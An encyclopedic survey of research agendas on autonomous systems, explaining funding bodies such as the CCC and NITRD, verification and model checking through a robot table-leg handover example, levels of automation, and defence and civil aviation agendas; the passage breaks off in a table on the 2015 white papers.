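# Research agendas for autonomous systems: safety, verification and human-machine interaction

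## What these research agendas are and the terms they use

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts towards a goal without direct control by a human operator. Driverless cars, inspection drones, planetary rovers and robots that work beside people in factories are common examples. A research agenda is a publication in which a group of researchers or a funder sets out the problems that researchers ought to work on, usually with reasons and sometimes in order of priority. Computing researchers have been writing agendas about autonomous systems since before 2015. Their main concern has been what evidence would justify trusting a machine to choose its own actions near people.

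That concern is weaker for ordinary automation. A welding arm on a car line repeats a fixed sequence inside a cage, and its engineers can list in advance nearly every situation it will meet. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) drew a similar contrast with civil aircraft and nuclear plants in *Assured Autonomy*. Certifying those is already slow and costly, but their operators can tightly restrict the surroundings and leave exceptional situations to people. An autonomous system has to choose its actions based on what its sensors report at the time. A white paper summarised by Wright (2015) in *CCC-led White Papers on the Science of Autonomy* adds that such a system must follow the rules and conventions of its surroundings while working from often imprecise information.

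Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that autonomy can keep people out of dangerous places, such as parts of nuclear sites, but makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. They acknowledge that many of the problems they list also affect conventional systems, and only become more pressing when a machine decides with little or no human oversight. The difference between automation and autonomy is therefore one of degree.

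### The kinds of agenda

A commissioned white paper, a short statement by a few invited authors, is the quickest kind of research agenda to produce. In May 2015 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that brings computing researchers together to write such documents, commissioned a set on autonomous systems. Wright reported that it had released eight by 25 June. One covered the subject as a whole, and others covered particular fields such as defence, healthcare, construction and disaster management.

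Workshop reports draw on more people. The organisers invite specialists for a few days, divide them into discussion groups and write up the results. In June 2024, Farrell and colleagues gathered 30 participants, mostly from two research communities that seldom met, one that proves properties of software and one that builds robots and software agents. The participants used eleven case studies as concrete examples to debate. The report came out in June 2026, and two years is a long delay in this field. Workshop reports are not binding, and Topcu and colleagues called theirs "an invitation - not a final statement".

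A consensus study has more formal standing. A national academy appoints a committee to study a set question until its members agree on findings, and outside reviewers examine the text before publication. The main recent example is the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It was carried out under a contract with Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, so an agenda from an official-looking source is not necessarily publicly funded.

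Funders also set priorities through calls for proposals, in which they offer money first and applicants supply much of the agenda. In *New funding opportunity*, a notice for its Expeditions in Computing programme, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invites research agendas that look at least ten years ahead and need one large team from several disciplines. Other calls are much narrower and specify the type of system and the kind of evidence the funder wants.

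### From a request to a funding call

The 2020 *Assured Autonomy* report began with a request from two working groups of federal officials, one on robotics and autonomous systems and the other on networked physical systems, according to Topcu's slides for a talk of the same title. The CCC sponsored the work. At a first workshop in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2019, participants listed the problems. At a second, in Phoenix in February 2020, they compared existing methods and current research with that list. A third, held online in July, covered draft findings and recommendations. More than 100 people from universities, companies, government and non-profit bodies took part, and the organisers published the report in October 2020.

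The Computing Research Association's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series* page describes the product of the last workshop as a roadmap for "building and refining research and development programs", and Topcu and colleagues wrote that they wanted government agencies to use their findings for that purpose. Federal officials had asked for the agenda and were also its intended users.

It is harder to establish whether a report then leads to funding. Christensen, Amato and colleagues (2021) give the clearest case in *A Roadmap for US Robotics*. With CCC support, 120 people from industry and universities wrote a first robotics roadmap, which reached a congressional caucus and federal agencies by May 2009. In 2011 the government launched the National Robotics Initiative, a research programme across several agencies, led by the NSF. Christensen and colleagues, who wrote a later edition of the roadmap,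 state that the first one resulted in the initiative. The order of events alone cannot exclude other causes, but the link is plausible and unusually direct.

NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, traces its working group on robotics and autonomous systems to the National Robotics Initiative, which had itself grown out of a research agenda. The working group dates from 2017 and was one of the two groups that later asked for the *Assured Autonomy* workshops, which were meant to produce another agenda. On the final slide about recommendations, Topcu suggested including assured autonomy in the next round of the National Robotics Initiative.

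The cycle can also start with a funding call. The NSF set up a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, aimed mainly at autonomous robots and control systems. In February 2025, researchers with grants from the programme met a wider group of AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and their discussions became a new research agenda, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Agendas produced this way are written by people who know the problems first-hand but may benefit from the spending they recommend. An agenda is therefore better evidence of what a research community wants to do than of what society most needs.

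### The CCC, NITRD and who pays for them

The CCC dates from 2006 and operates under a cooperative agreement between the NSF, which funds it, and the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories. It holds workshops, publishes white papers and responds when federal agencies ask the public for advice on research priorities. According to the grants database HigherGov, the NSF had committed $5.2 million by August 2025 under an agreement that began in January 2024. In August 2026, the NSF renewed its support for four years, to 2030 (Mackoul, 2026, *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*).

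NITRD stands for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development. Congress created the programme in 1991 under another name, and it operates under the White House's science office. Its research money comes from the budgets of separate agencies, so NITRD's description of itself as the country's primary source of federally funded research in advanced computing is slightly misleading. The programme keeps those agencies informed of one another's work and reports their combined spending to Congress. According to NITRD's *Organization* page, 23 agencies are members, and their representatives meet in person three times a year. Most of the coordination happens in working groups, which the governing subcommittee can create, reorganise or close when an agency or the administration asks. A small office supports the programme, and the members share the office's cost in proportion to the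 research spending they report, with a minimum of $25,000 each.

Agencies report their spending under twelve subject headings. NITRD (2026) gives these figures for the two headings that match the working groups behind the 2020 report, along with the totals for the NSF and for the whole programme:

| Millions of dollars | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, President's request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
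| Robotics and autonomous systems | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |
| Networked physical systems | 215.9 | 252.2 | 91.5 |
| NSF, all headings | 2,014.7 | 1,961.9 | 836.4 |
| All agencies, all headings | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |

The last column shows requests, and actual spending depends on what Congress appropriates. The President requested about a third less than the 2025 estimate for robotics and autonomous systems, and less than half the 2025 estimate for the NSF's computing research. The stated priorities also differ between documents. On an undated page about its robotics working group, NITRD lists the "responsible, ethical, and safe use of robotics" among the group's aims, along with wider and more equitable participation. Under the matching aim in the 2026 budget document, NITRD mentions physical safety, security and performance, but not ethics or participation.

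### A robot that hands over a table leg

The technical terms in these agendas are easiest to explain with one example, BERT 2, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied it in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. BERT 2 and a person assemble a table together, and the critical step is when the robot hands over a table leg. Ten years later, Farrell and colleagues chose the same task as one of their eleven case studies.

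The handover goes as follows. The worker signals the robot to begin. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The worker replies, looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. The robot's software then checks three yes-or-no conditions:

- Gaze: a motion-tracking system follows the worker's head, to estimate whether the worker is looking at the leg.
- Location: the same system measures whether the worker's hand is on the leg.
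- Pressure: small changes in the position of the robot's fingers indicate whether the worker is taking the weight.

If all three conditions hold within a time limit, the robot lets go. Otherwise, it must keep its grip and end the attempt. Because a falling table leg can injure someone, the robot is a safety-critical system, which the National Academies define as an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment.

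A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Webster and colleagues started from sentences in plain English, partly inspired by international standards for robots. "If the human is not ready, the robot shall not hand over the object" is a safety requirement, which means that something bad must never happen. They also required the robot to hand over the object if the human is ready. This is a liveness requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen. A specification needs both types, because a robot that never opened its hand would meet the safety requirement. Other requirements are numerical. The robot's hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of a person, and at least 95% of handovers in a factory should succeed.

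Plain English leaves room for dispute about what "ready" means. For mathematical checking, Webster and colleagues turned the liveness requirement into a formula, which in slightly shortened form reads:

G (sensors_OK ⟹ F released)

G stands for "at every moment from now on", the arrow for "implies" and F for "eventually". The formula requires that whenever the sensors have reported correct gaze, pressure and location, the robot eventually releases the leg. The translation replaced the worker's readiness with a report from sensors, and a successful handover with the opening of the robot's hand. Webster and colleagues point out that the worker might still drop the leg afterwards.

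*Verification* means showing that a system or its model meets its specification. One way is model checking, in which a program explores every state a model can reach and either confirms that a property holds or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. Model checking is one of the *formal methods*, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system or its model. The model for BERT 2 has nine parts: the worker, the worker's gaze, pressure and hand position, the robot, its three sensors, and a clock. Because real sensors make mistakes, the model includes error rates, and the checker can calculate the probability that a property holds.

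*Validation* means showing that the specification and the system serve the real need in the real setting. For example, a worker might look at the leg, hold it and pull while off balance. The three conditions would hold and the robot would let go as specified, but the leg might still land on someone's foot. Checking the software against the formula cannot reveal that the formula left something out. Engineers have to watch people use the robot to find such omissions, so Webster and colleagues added simulations and trials with volunteers to their formal model.

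Every such result also depends on the *operational domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a car these might be certain roads, speeds and weather, while for the handover they include the person. Webster and colleagues assumed someone who is familiar with the robot and intends to complete the task, which excludes a visitor to the factory and perhaps an exhausted worker at the end of a shift. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. Topcu and colleagues insist that an argument for assurance is useful only in its intended context. Engineers often set out this argument and its evidence in a document called an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* when the claim is about safety.

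BERT 2 relies on a laboratory motion-tracking system, which few factories would want to install. A commercial version might instead use an ordinary camera and a neural network trained on pictures of people to judge where the worker is looking. That network would be a *learning-enabled component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody writes down the rule it follows, so an engineer cannot check the rule line by line against the specification. The network may also perform poorly when workers wear safety goggles or the light is dim, if its training pictures included neither. Such a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*.

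### Why a proof about the robot is not enough

In their formal model, Webster and colleagues set the probability that the worker becomes bored or distracted to zero and assumed that the worker's gaze, pressure and hand position are always right. This was reasonable because they wanted to examine the robot's reliability first, and they noted that others could change the numbers. But a proof from this model applies only to a worker who stays attentive and makes none of these errors.

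Suppose the worker looks away while still holding and pulling the leg. Lacking measurements, Webster and colleagues assumed that each sensor is right 95% of the time, so a single gaze reading has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the worker is looking. The robot in their model keeps taking readings until the sensors report that all three conditions are met or the time runs out. If the errors are independent and the other two sensors read correctly, the chance of at least one false gaze reading in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten readings and more than half after fourteen. The waiting rule helps an attentive worker whom a sensor has missed, but it also makes the robot likely to release the leg to an inattentive one.

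An engineer could make the robot wait for several correct gaze readings in a row. That would reduce false releases, but the robot would also hold on to the leg more often when the worker was ready, and the success rate might fall below the 95% that the factory needs. Workers might also start to tug harder when the robot didn't let go. Alternatively, the robot could sound a tone before letting go, to bring the worker's eyes back to the leg. Whether that works depends on how workers respond to the tone after hearing it a hundred times in a day, and someone would have to measure that response before putting a figure for the worker's attention into the model.

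## Before 2015: separate research on human operators and on software proofs

Whether the handover robot drops a table leg depends on both its software and the worker's behaviour. Before 2015, most researchers studied one or the other. Human-factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, observed operators in cockpits and control rooms. Computer scientists worked on proving that programs and circuits meet their specifications.

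### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. No robot could then do such work alone, so designers had to decide how much of each task to give to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank set out the choices as ten levels, which in shortened form are:

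1. The person makes every decision, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to carry it out.
5. The computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves.
6. The computer announces its action early enough for the person to stop it.
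7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and decides whether the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell anyone.

A distracted operator delays the job at level 5, where nothing happens without approval, but can let a mistake through at level 6, where the action goes ahead unless someone objects.

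In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They gave each function its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, because a single number poorly describes a machine that gathers information automatically but leaves the decision to a person. BERT 2, the handover robot, is highly automatic on all four. If it instead lit a lamp when its three conditions held and waited for the worker to press a button, only the choice of action would move to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers compare such options mainly by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance and loss of skill.

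Levels of automation soon appeared in official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of them, and in 2014 the engineering society SAE published six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Sheridan had said in 2000 that people were taking the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may describe operators of complex systems poorly, which would explain why the models' predictions don't match what people see in practice.

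### The tasks that automation leaves to people

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leftover work is often harder than the original job. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

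Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies of process plants in which experienced operators moved the output to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while novices overshot in both directions. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may therefore perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

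The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't prepare this way.

Watching is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its reasoning as it works, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

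Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, although no one can simulate an unknown fault. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the plant is beyond control. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise on the real plant.

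*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page review of other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft. In the experiments it cites on computer assistance, people did better by hand with a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a realistic cockpit simulator. Bainbridge therefore argues that automation can create new difficulties for people, even if it makes a system safer overall. A 2017 paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, proposes further research on the same problems, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to human-factors engineering itself. Engineers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, although their own procedures and training depend on people's ability to adapt.

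### Automation as a team player

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues started from how people coordinate. People who work together make what the researchers called a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. They also need to predict and direct one another and keep enough shared knowledge to understand each other's signals.

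From this, Klein and colleagues derived ten requirements for an automated teammate. It must keep to the compact, model what the other members intend, behave predictably, accept direction and make its status and intentions obvious. It must also interpret other members' signals, negotiate goals, plan jointly with people, help direct their attention and limit the effort of coordination.

Klein and colleagues gave the example of an autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing. The crew may notice nothing unusual until the autopilot nears the limit of its authority, and then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the plane was getting harder to hold level. Engineers usually address this problem with an alarm set to a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observed that such alarms tend to trigger too early, and so too often, or too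 late.

The requirements can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, so the operator may become reluctant to adapt in return. Klein and colleagues thought no automation available or foreseeable at the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact, but suggested that future machines might take part as a young child or a novice does. They reported no experiment showing that a machine meeting the ten requirements performs better. Their paper is an early research agenda for what researchers now call human-autonomy teaming.

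### How model checking works

Meanwhile, computer scientists were developing model checking. In 1977 Amir Pnueli, an Israeli computer scientist, proposed describing the behaviour of programs in temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. Its operators include G ("always") and F ("eventually"), which appear in the handover formula, as well as X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently worked out how a computer could check such formulas by searching a model.

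A model consists of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the model records, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. A small model of the table-leg handover needs five states:

| State | Robot's hand | Worker gripping? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot offers the leg | closed | no | 1, 2 |
| 2. Worker grips the leg | closed | yes | 1, 2, 3 |
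| 3. Software has sent the release command | closed | yes | 4, 5 |
| 4. Worker has the leg | open | yes | 1 |
| 5. Leg falls | open | no | 5 |

State 3 is there because the robot's fingers take a moment to open after the command. The step from state 4 back to state 1 represents the robot offering another leg.

The robot must never release the leg unless the worker is gripping it. In temporal logic this is:

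G (open ⟹ grip)

The checker begins in state 1 and keeps a record of the states it has visited:

1. In state 1 the hand is closed, so the property holds. The only new state it can reach is 2.
2. In state 2 the hand is closed. The only new state it can reach is 3.
3. In state 3 the hand is closed. The checker adds states 4 and 5 to its list.
4. In state 4 the hand is open and the worker is gripping, so the property holds. The only next state is 1, which the checker has already visited.
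5. In state 5 the hand is open and the worker is not gripping. The property fails.

The checker then reports the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 5 as a *counterexample*, in which the worker grips the leg, the software sends the command, and the worker lets go before the fingers open. An engineer might run a thousand trials without a worker letting go in that fraction of a second.

Suppose the engineer makes the robot keep measuring the grip while its fingers open, and close them again if the worker lets go. In the model, the step from 3 to 5 becomes a step from 3 to 1. The checker now finds only states 1 to 4, and the property holds in all of them. The result covers every sequence of handovers, however long, because each is a path through these four states.

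The engineer also needs a liveness requirement that a grip must eventually lead to a release: G (grip ⟹ F open). The repaired model violates this requirement, and the counterexamples are now loops. In one, the robot stays in state 2 forever and never sends the command, which the engineer can fix with a deadline. In another, the worker keeps gripping and letting go, so the model alternates between states 2 and 1 forever. No software can prevent this, so the engineer must assume that the worker eventually holds on for long enough.

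### Why the number of states multiplies

Five states are easy to search. But each new part of a model can be in any of its states while the others are in any of theirs, so the numbers multiply. If the parts have k₁, k₂, … kₙ states, the whole model can have up to k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ. For a more detailed handover robot, the total might grow like this:

| Part added to the model | Multiplies the total by | Maximum number of states |
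|---|---:|---:|
| Robot with five modes, such as offering and releasing | 5 | 5 |
| Worker's gaze, hand position and grip, each right or wrong | 8 | 40 |
| Three yes-or-no sensor readings | 8 | 320 |
| Clock that counts 60 seconds | 60 | 19,200 |
| Second worker, with three more sensors | 64 | 1,228,800 |
| Second robot with its own clock | 300 | 368,640,000 |

A model with 300 yes-or-no variables has up to 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could list. The checker may visit fewer, because some combinations never occur. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of states *state explosion*. By the early 1990s, they could check some circuit designs with more than 10²⁰ states by using compact formulas to represent whole sets of states.

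Robots add a further difficulty because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Engineers often replace these values with a few categories, such as "within 10 centimetres of a person" and "further away". A proof about the simplified model holds for the robot only if the categories preserve every difference that matters to the property being proved.

Researchers can keep the model small by checking only the software that makes decisions. By the early 2010s, some researchers had checked an unmanned aircraft's decision-making program against a selection of the rules of the air that human pilots follow. They assumed that engineers would verify the rest of the software by standard methods. How strongly such a proof supports certification depends on how closely the model matches the aircraft and how well the formulas capture the rules' meaning.

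### The case against levels in 2012

Military experience brought questions about human operators and software into one agenda. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense on how to use autonomy "more aggressively". It defined autonomy as a capability that people delegate to a machine within programmed limits, which means that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

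The task force had reviewed many defence-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended that the department abandon the idea. It objected mainly that levels direct designers' attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one setting for a whole mission. In practice, a drone might hold its course automatically while a person operates the camera, so it would be at two levels at once, and the division of work might change before landing.

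According to the Defense Science Board, planners had also misunderstood Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment, but the military services had treated it as a series of levels for developers to advance through. The board blamed this for brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but fail in others, and for the extra staff needed to make up for their shortcomings. It added that talk of levels made commanders more afraid of uncontrolled machines.

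The objection to a single level per vehicle is convincing, though the 2000 model, with its four functions, had already met part of it. The evidence that levels caused brittle designs is weaker. The board relied largely on briefings, site visits and examples, and its own report documents another likely cause, the military's rush to use unfinished systems in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The board evidently found the shorthand hard to give up, since its chapter on testing refers to what happens "as the level of autonomy increases".

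The board proposed examining each design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would ask which decisions the machine supports, from steering one vehicle to commanding a mission, and how the division of work between people and the machine changes from take-off to landing. They would also examine what burdens each improvement creates elsewhere. For instance, planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air for reconnaissance, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. At the time, it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol.

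No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the military put it into use. Existing tests followed a script and compared each response with a written requirement, which works badly when a machine can choose among several acceptable responses. On test ranges, a vehicle that left its planned path could trigger a safety mechanism that destroyed it. The board asked for research on choosing test cases, simulating realistic conditions, measuring operators' trust and showing operators why a machine had made a decision.

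The department adopted at least some of the board's priorities. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing at an industry conference, began with the board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. The roadmap's four research areas closely match the four subjects that the board had emphasised: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of many vehicles, and testing and verification. The roadmap does not show whether engineers designed anything differently as a result.

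### The civil aviation agenda of 2014

Civil aviation had a stricter safety system to protect. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) is a consensus study from the body that then carried out studies for the National Academies. The National Research Council produced it under a contract with NASA. The committee wrote of "increasingly autonomous" systems, which placed them on a continuous scale between today's autopilots and aircraft that need no pilot. It identified fourteen barriers:

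- Technology: limited radio bandwidth, cybersecurity, decisions by adaptive or nondeterministic systems, compatibility with old aircraft, cooperation between people and machines, machine perception, the growing complexity of the airspace, and verification and validation.
- Regulation: access to airspace for unmanned aircraft, the certification process, safety standards written for aircraft with people aboard, and trust in adaptive or nondeterministic systems.
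- Other: the law and public concern about privacy and safety.

Adaptive systems change their behaviour as they gain experience, and nondeterministic systems may respond differently to identical inputs. Both properties undermine tests that rely on a predictable output for each input. The National Research Council judged four barriers especially hard: decision-making by such systems, trust in them, their certification, and verification and validation.

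The National Research Council described the practice at the time as examining all of a system's states in all known conditions, which it considered neither practical nor affordable for autonomous systems. One reason is state explosion, and another is learning, because a proof about a program's transitions may no longer apply once the program has changed them. The council therefore wanted methods that go beyond comparing inputs with outputs, and suggested that regulators might have to keep monitoring a system after certifying it.

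It proposed eight research projects and named four as the most urgent and difficult:

- Behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems: develop mathematical models of how they change, and ways to set limits on what they do.
- Operation without continuous human oversight: build systems that detect failures, avoid other aircraft and recover safely while nobody is watching. One option was a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted volume of airspace and could be certified even if the drone's other systems were not.
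- Modelling and simulation: run millions of scenarios to estimate risk, and find ways to validate the simulators themselves.
- Verification, validation and certification: write new standards, improve test environments and make the logic behind a system's decisions visible.

The other four projects covered trust, the roles of people and machines, gains in safety and efficiency, and unconventional technologies such as open-source software. The committee chose the projects by hearing from experts, compiling its members' individual lists and discussing them until it reached consensus, so the ranking reflects informed opinion. It is slightly odd that the committee counted trust among the four hardest barriers and wrote that the importance of human roles "cannot be overstated", yet put the projects on trust and human roles in the less urgent or less difficult group. AIAA (2025), a paper from the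 American aerospace engineers' society, still covers both sides of the agenda, with separate headings for human-autonomy teaming and for verification and certification.

Much of the National Research Council committee's account of pilots agrees with Bainbridge. The committee found that automation had made flying safer overall, but that pilots who relied on it could lose proficiency and then hesitate to take control even when the automation was clearly faulty. The autopilots of the time disengaged after a failure they could not handle, and the sudden workload could be more than anyone should expect of a pilot.

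The project on operation without continuous oversight was meant to let machines handle more of these failures themselves. It also included research on how often a person should check in, with one suggestion being every 15 minutes. The control-room operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least that long to get a feel for the plant before taking over. A drone surveying a farm is much simpler than a chemical plant, and its operator might catch up in seconds. With a more complex system, the operator might still be catching up when the next check was due.

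## 2015 to 2016: machine learning becomes the expected route to autonomy

In 2014, the National Research Council treated learning mainly as an obstacle, because regulators had no good way to certify an aircraft whose behaviour changes with experience. A year later, the researchers recruited by the CCC to write about autonomous systems presented learning as the most promising way to build them.

Their series consists of a general paper and eight companion papers, each of which adds a subject to the general paper's title. In the general paper, *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2015), Hager, Rus and colleagues distinguished automation from autonomy. Engineers can usually test an automated system on every input, or at least a representative set, but nobody can write rules for every situation an autonomous system may face. An autonomous system must also notice when its goal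 conflicts with limits such as traffic laws, and fail gracefully.

Hager and colleagues asked how autonomous systems acquire their abilities, how machines can perceive well enough to act, how people and machines can tell each other what they intend, and what policies society needs. They also asked how engineers can build a reliable system from many parts. If a robot needs 50 parts that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all 50 work at once only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). *Next Generation Robotics* (2016) repeated many of these questions a year later.

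### Learning from rewards

In *Paths*, Abbeel, Goldberg and colleagues (2015) asked how systems acquire their abilities. Traditional programming had produced little robust autonomy. They noted that surgeons perform roughly 1,000 operations under an expert's supervision before they master the job, and that robots might also need to learn by practice and instruction. Their three research directions were deep reinforcement learning, teaching by people, and cloud robotics, in which robots use data and computers on a network.

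Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Its best-known success in 2015 was supervised learning, in which a network studies labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and learns to label new ones. Abbeel and colleagues considered this a poor fit for most autonomous systems, because a robot's actions change what it sees next.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it observes its situation, called the state *s*, and chooses an action *a*. It then receives a reward *r*, a number that the designer has attached to the outcome, and reaches a new state *s′*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

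r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking each action in each state. After every action, the system corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The bracket is therefore the difference between the action's value estimated from the latest experience and the old estimate. The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

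Suppose the table-leg robot learned this way when to let go, with a reward of 10 for a successful handover and −100 for a dropped leg. All its estimates start at zero, and α is 0.1. It opens its hand while the worker isn't gripping, the leg falls and the attempt ends. The estimate for releasing without a grip becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−100 − 0) = −10. Later it releases the leg into a firm grip, and that estimate becomes 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1. The estimates now favour holding on when the worker isn't gripping and letting go when the worker is, but the robot had to drop a leg to learn when to hold on.

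A table of estimates works for a handful of states. With a camera, almost every image is a new state, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate the values or choose the action directly. By 2015, such networks had played Atari video games at a human level, and early experiments had trained others to control a robot's movements from camera images. Abbeel and colleagues listed four challenges for using the method on physical machines:

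- Data: one robot is unlikely to gather enough experience, so it must also learn from simulation, other robots and perhaps online videos.
- Exploration: the robot has to try out a vast range of actions efficiently and safely.
- Memory and goals: most practical tasks require more than a reaction to the current image. A robot may need to remember an object that has moved out of sight.
- Teaching: the method needs a way to include instruction from people.

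They gave exploration only one sentence, although it is the challenge most directly related to safety. A robot can't drop a million table legs while it learns, the way a program can harmlessly lose a million video games. Simulation lets the accidents happen in software, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real workshop.

### Teachers, networks and trust

People often know things about a job that they have never written down. Abbeel and colleagues cited aircraft carriers, where veteran deck operators planned more efficient routes for aircraft than an autonomous system did by using rules of thumb from their training. A robot might learn such rules by watching, by practising under a coach or by receiving corrections. Communication in the other direction is harder, because a system that learns from data often cannot represent what it has learned in a form people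 understand. People then cannot tell why it made a decision and may not trust it. Abbeel and colleagues also asked, but did not answer, which mistakes a learning robot should be allowed to make, since human students need to make some.

Through the cloud, robots could use large libraries of images and maps, extra computing power and other robots' experience. For example, a robot unsure of an object's exact shape could have many remote computers simulate grasps on slightly different versions of it, then choose the grip that succeeded most often. But a network connection can slow down or fail. Abbeel and colleagues pointed to speech recognition on phones, where the phone and the cloud process the same recording and the software uses the best result available after a reasonable delay. A robot could fall back on its own computer in the same way.

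The connection also creates privacy and security risks. A household robot's cameras may send pictures of the home to a remote server, a factory robot may reveal trade secrets, and a hacker could take control of either. Abbeel and colleagues expected people to trust autonomous cars as they trust cruise control, but to lose that trust quickly after an injury. They added that robots also need some way to judge people, because someone might deliberately teach a robot to cause harm.

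### Priorities in defence, transport and other fields

In *Defense*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) wanted machines that would let fewer soldiers do more. They hoped that one soldier could deploy a swarm of vehicles with almost no effort, and that one bomb-disposal technician could operate several robots instead of steering a single one by remote control. They also criticized military purchasing, because the Army and Marines were acquiring small robots through procedures designed for tanks and planes. On ethics, they asked how to protect civilians in war and what would happen if police used the technology at home, but did not propose research projects to answer these questions.

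Lee and Pokutta (2015), in *Transportation*, began by blaming human error for most of the 41,000 annual deaths on US highways. Their research list included laser sensors, which then cost more than the car and worked poorly in rain and snow. It also included radio links between vehicles, protection against hacking, and ways to cope with road closures and erratic pedestrians. After a Germanwings pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in March 2015, Lee and Pokutta suggested that an air traffic controller could have activated an autonomous system to take over the plane. This conflicts with the aim of protecting against hacking, because an attacker could use the same remote switch.

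The remaining papers also reflect their fields. *Service* (Allen and Christensen, 2015) concentrated on robots for homes and hotels. *Healthcare* (Hager and Horvitz, 2015) proposed, as a demanding test problem, a machine that would watch over a weak patient at home and gently clear the patient's airway when needed. In *Aerial Earth Science*, Hsieh, Sukhatme and colleagues (2015) wanted one operator to supervise many aircraft. In *Construction*, Skibniewski and Golparvar-Fard (2015) wanted sensors that compare building work with the plan. According to Wright, the disaster-management paper proposed software that would filter out the 90 to 99% of situations that need no human attention.

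### How much the white papers say about verification

The National Research Council had ranked verification and validation among its four hardest problems only a year earlier. The CCC papers come closest to the subject in these passages:

| Paper | Closest approach to verification |
|---|---|
| General: Hager and colleagues | Asks how to ensure safety, but discusses no method |
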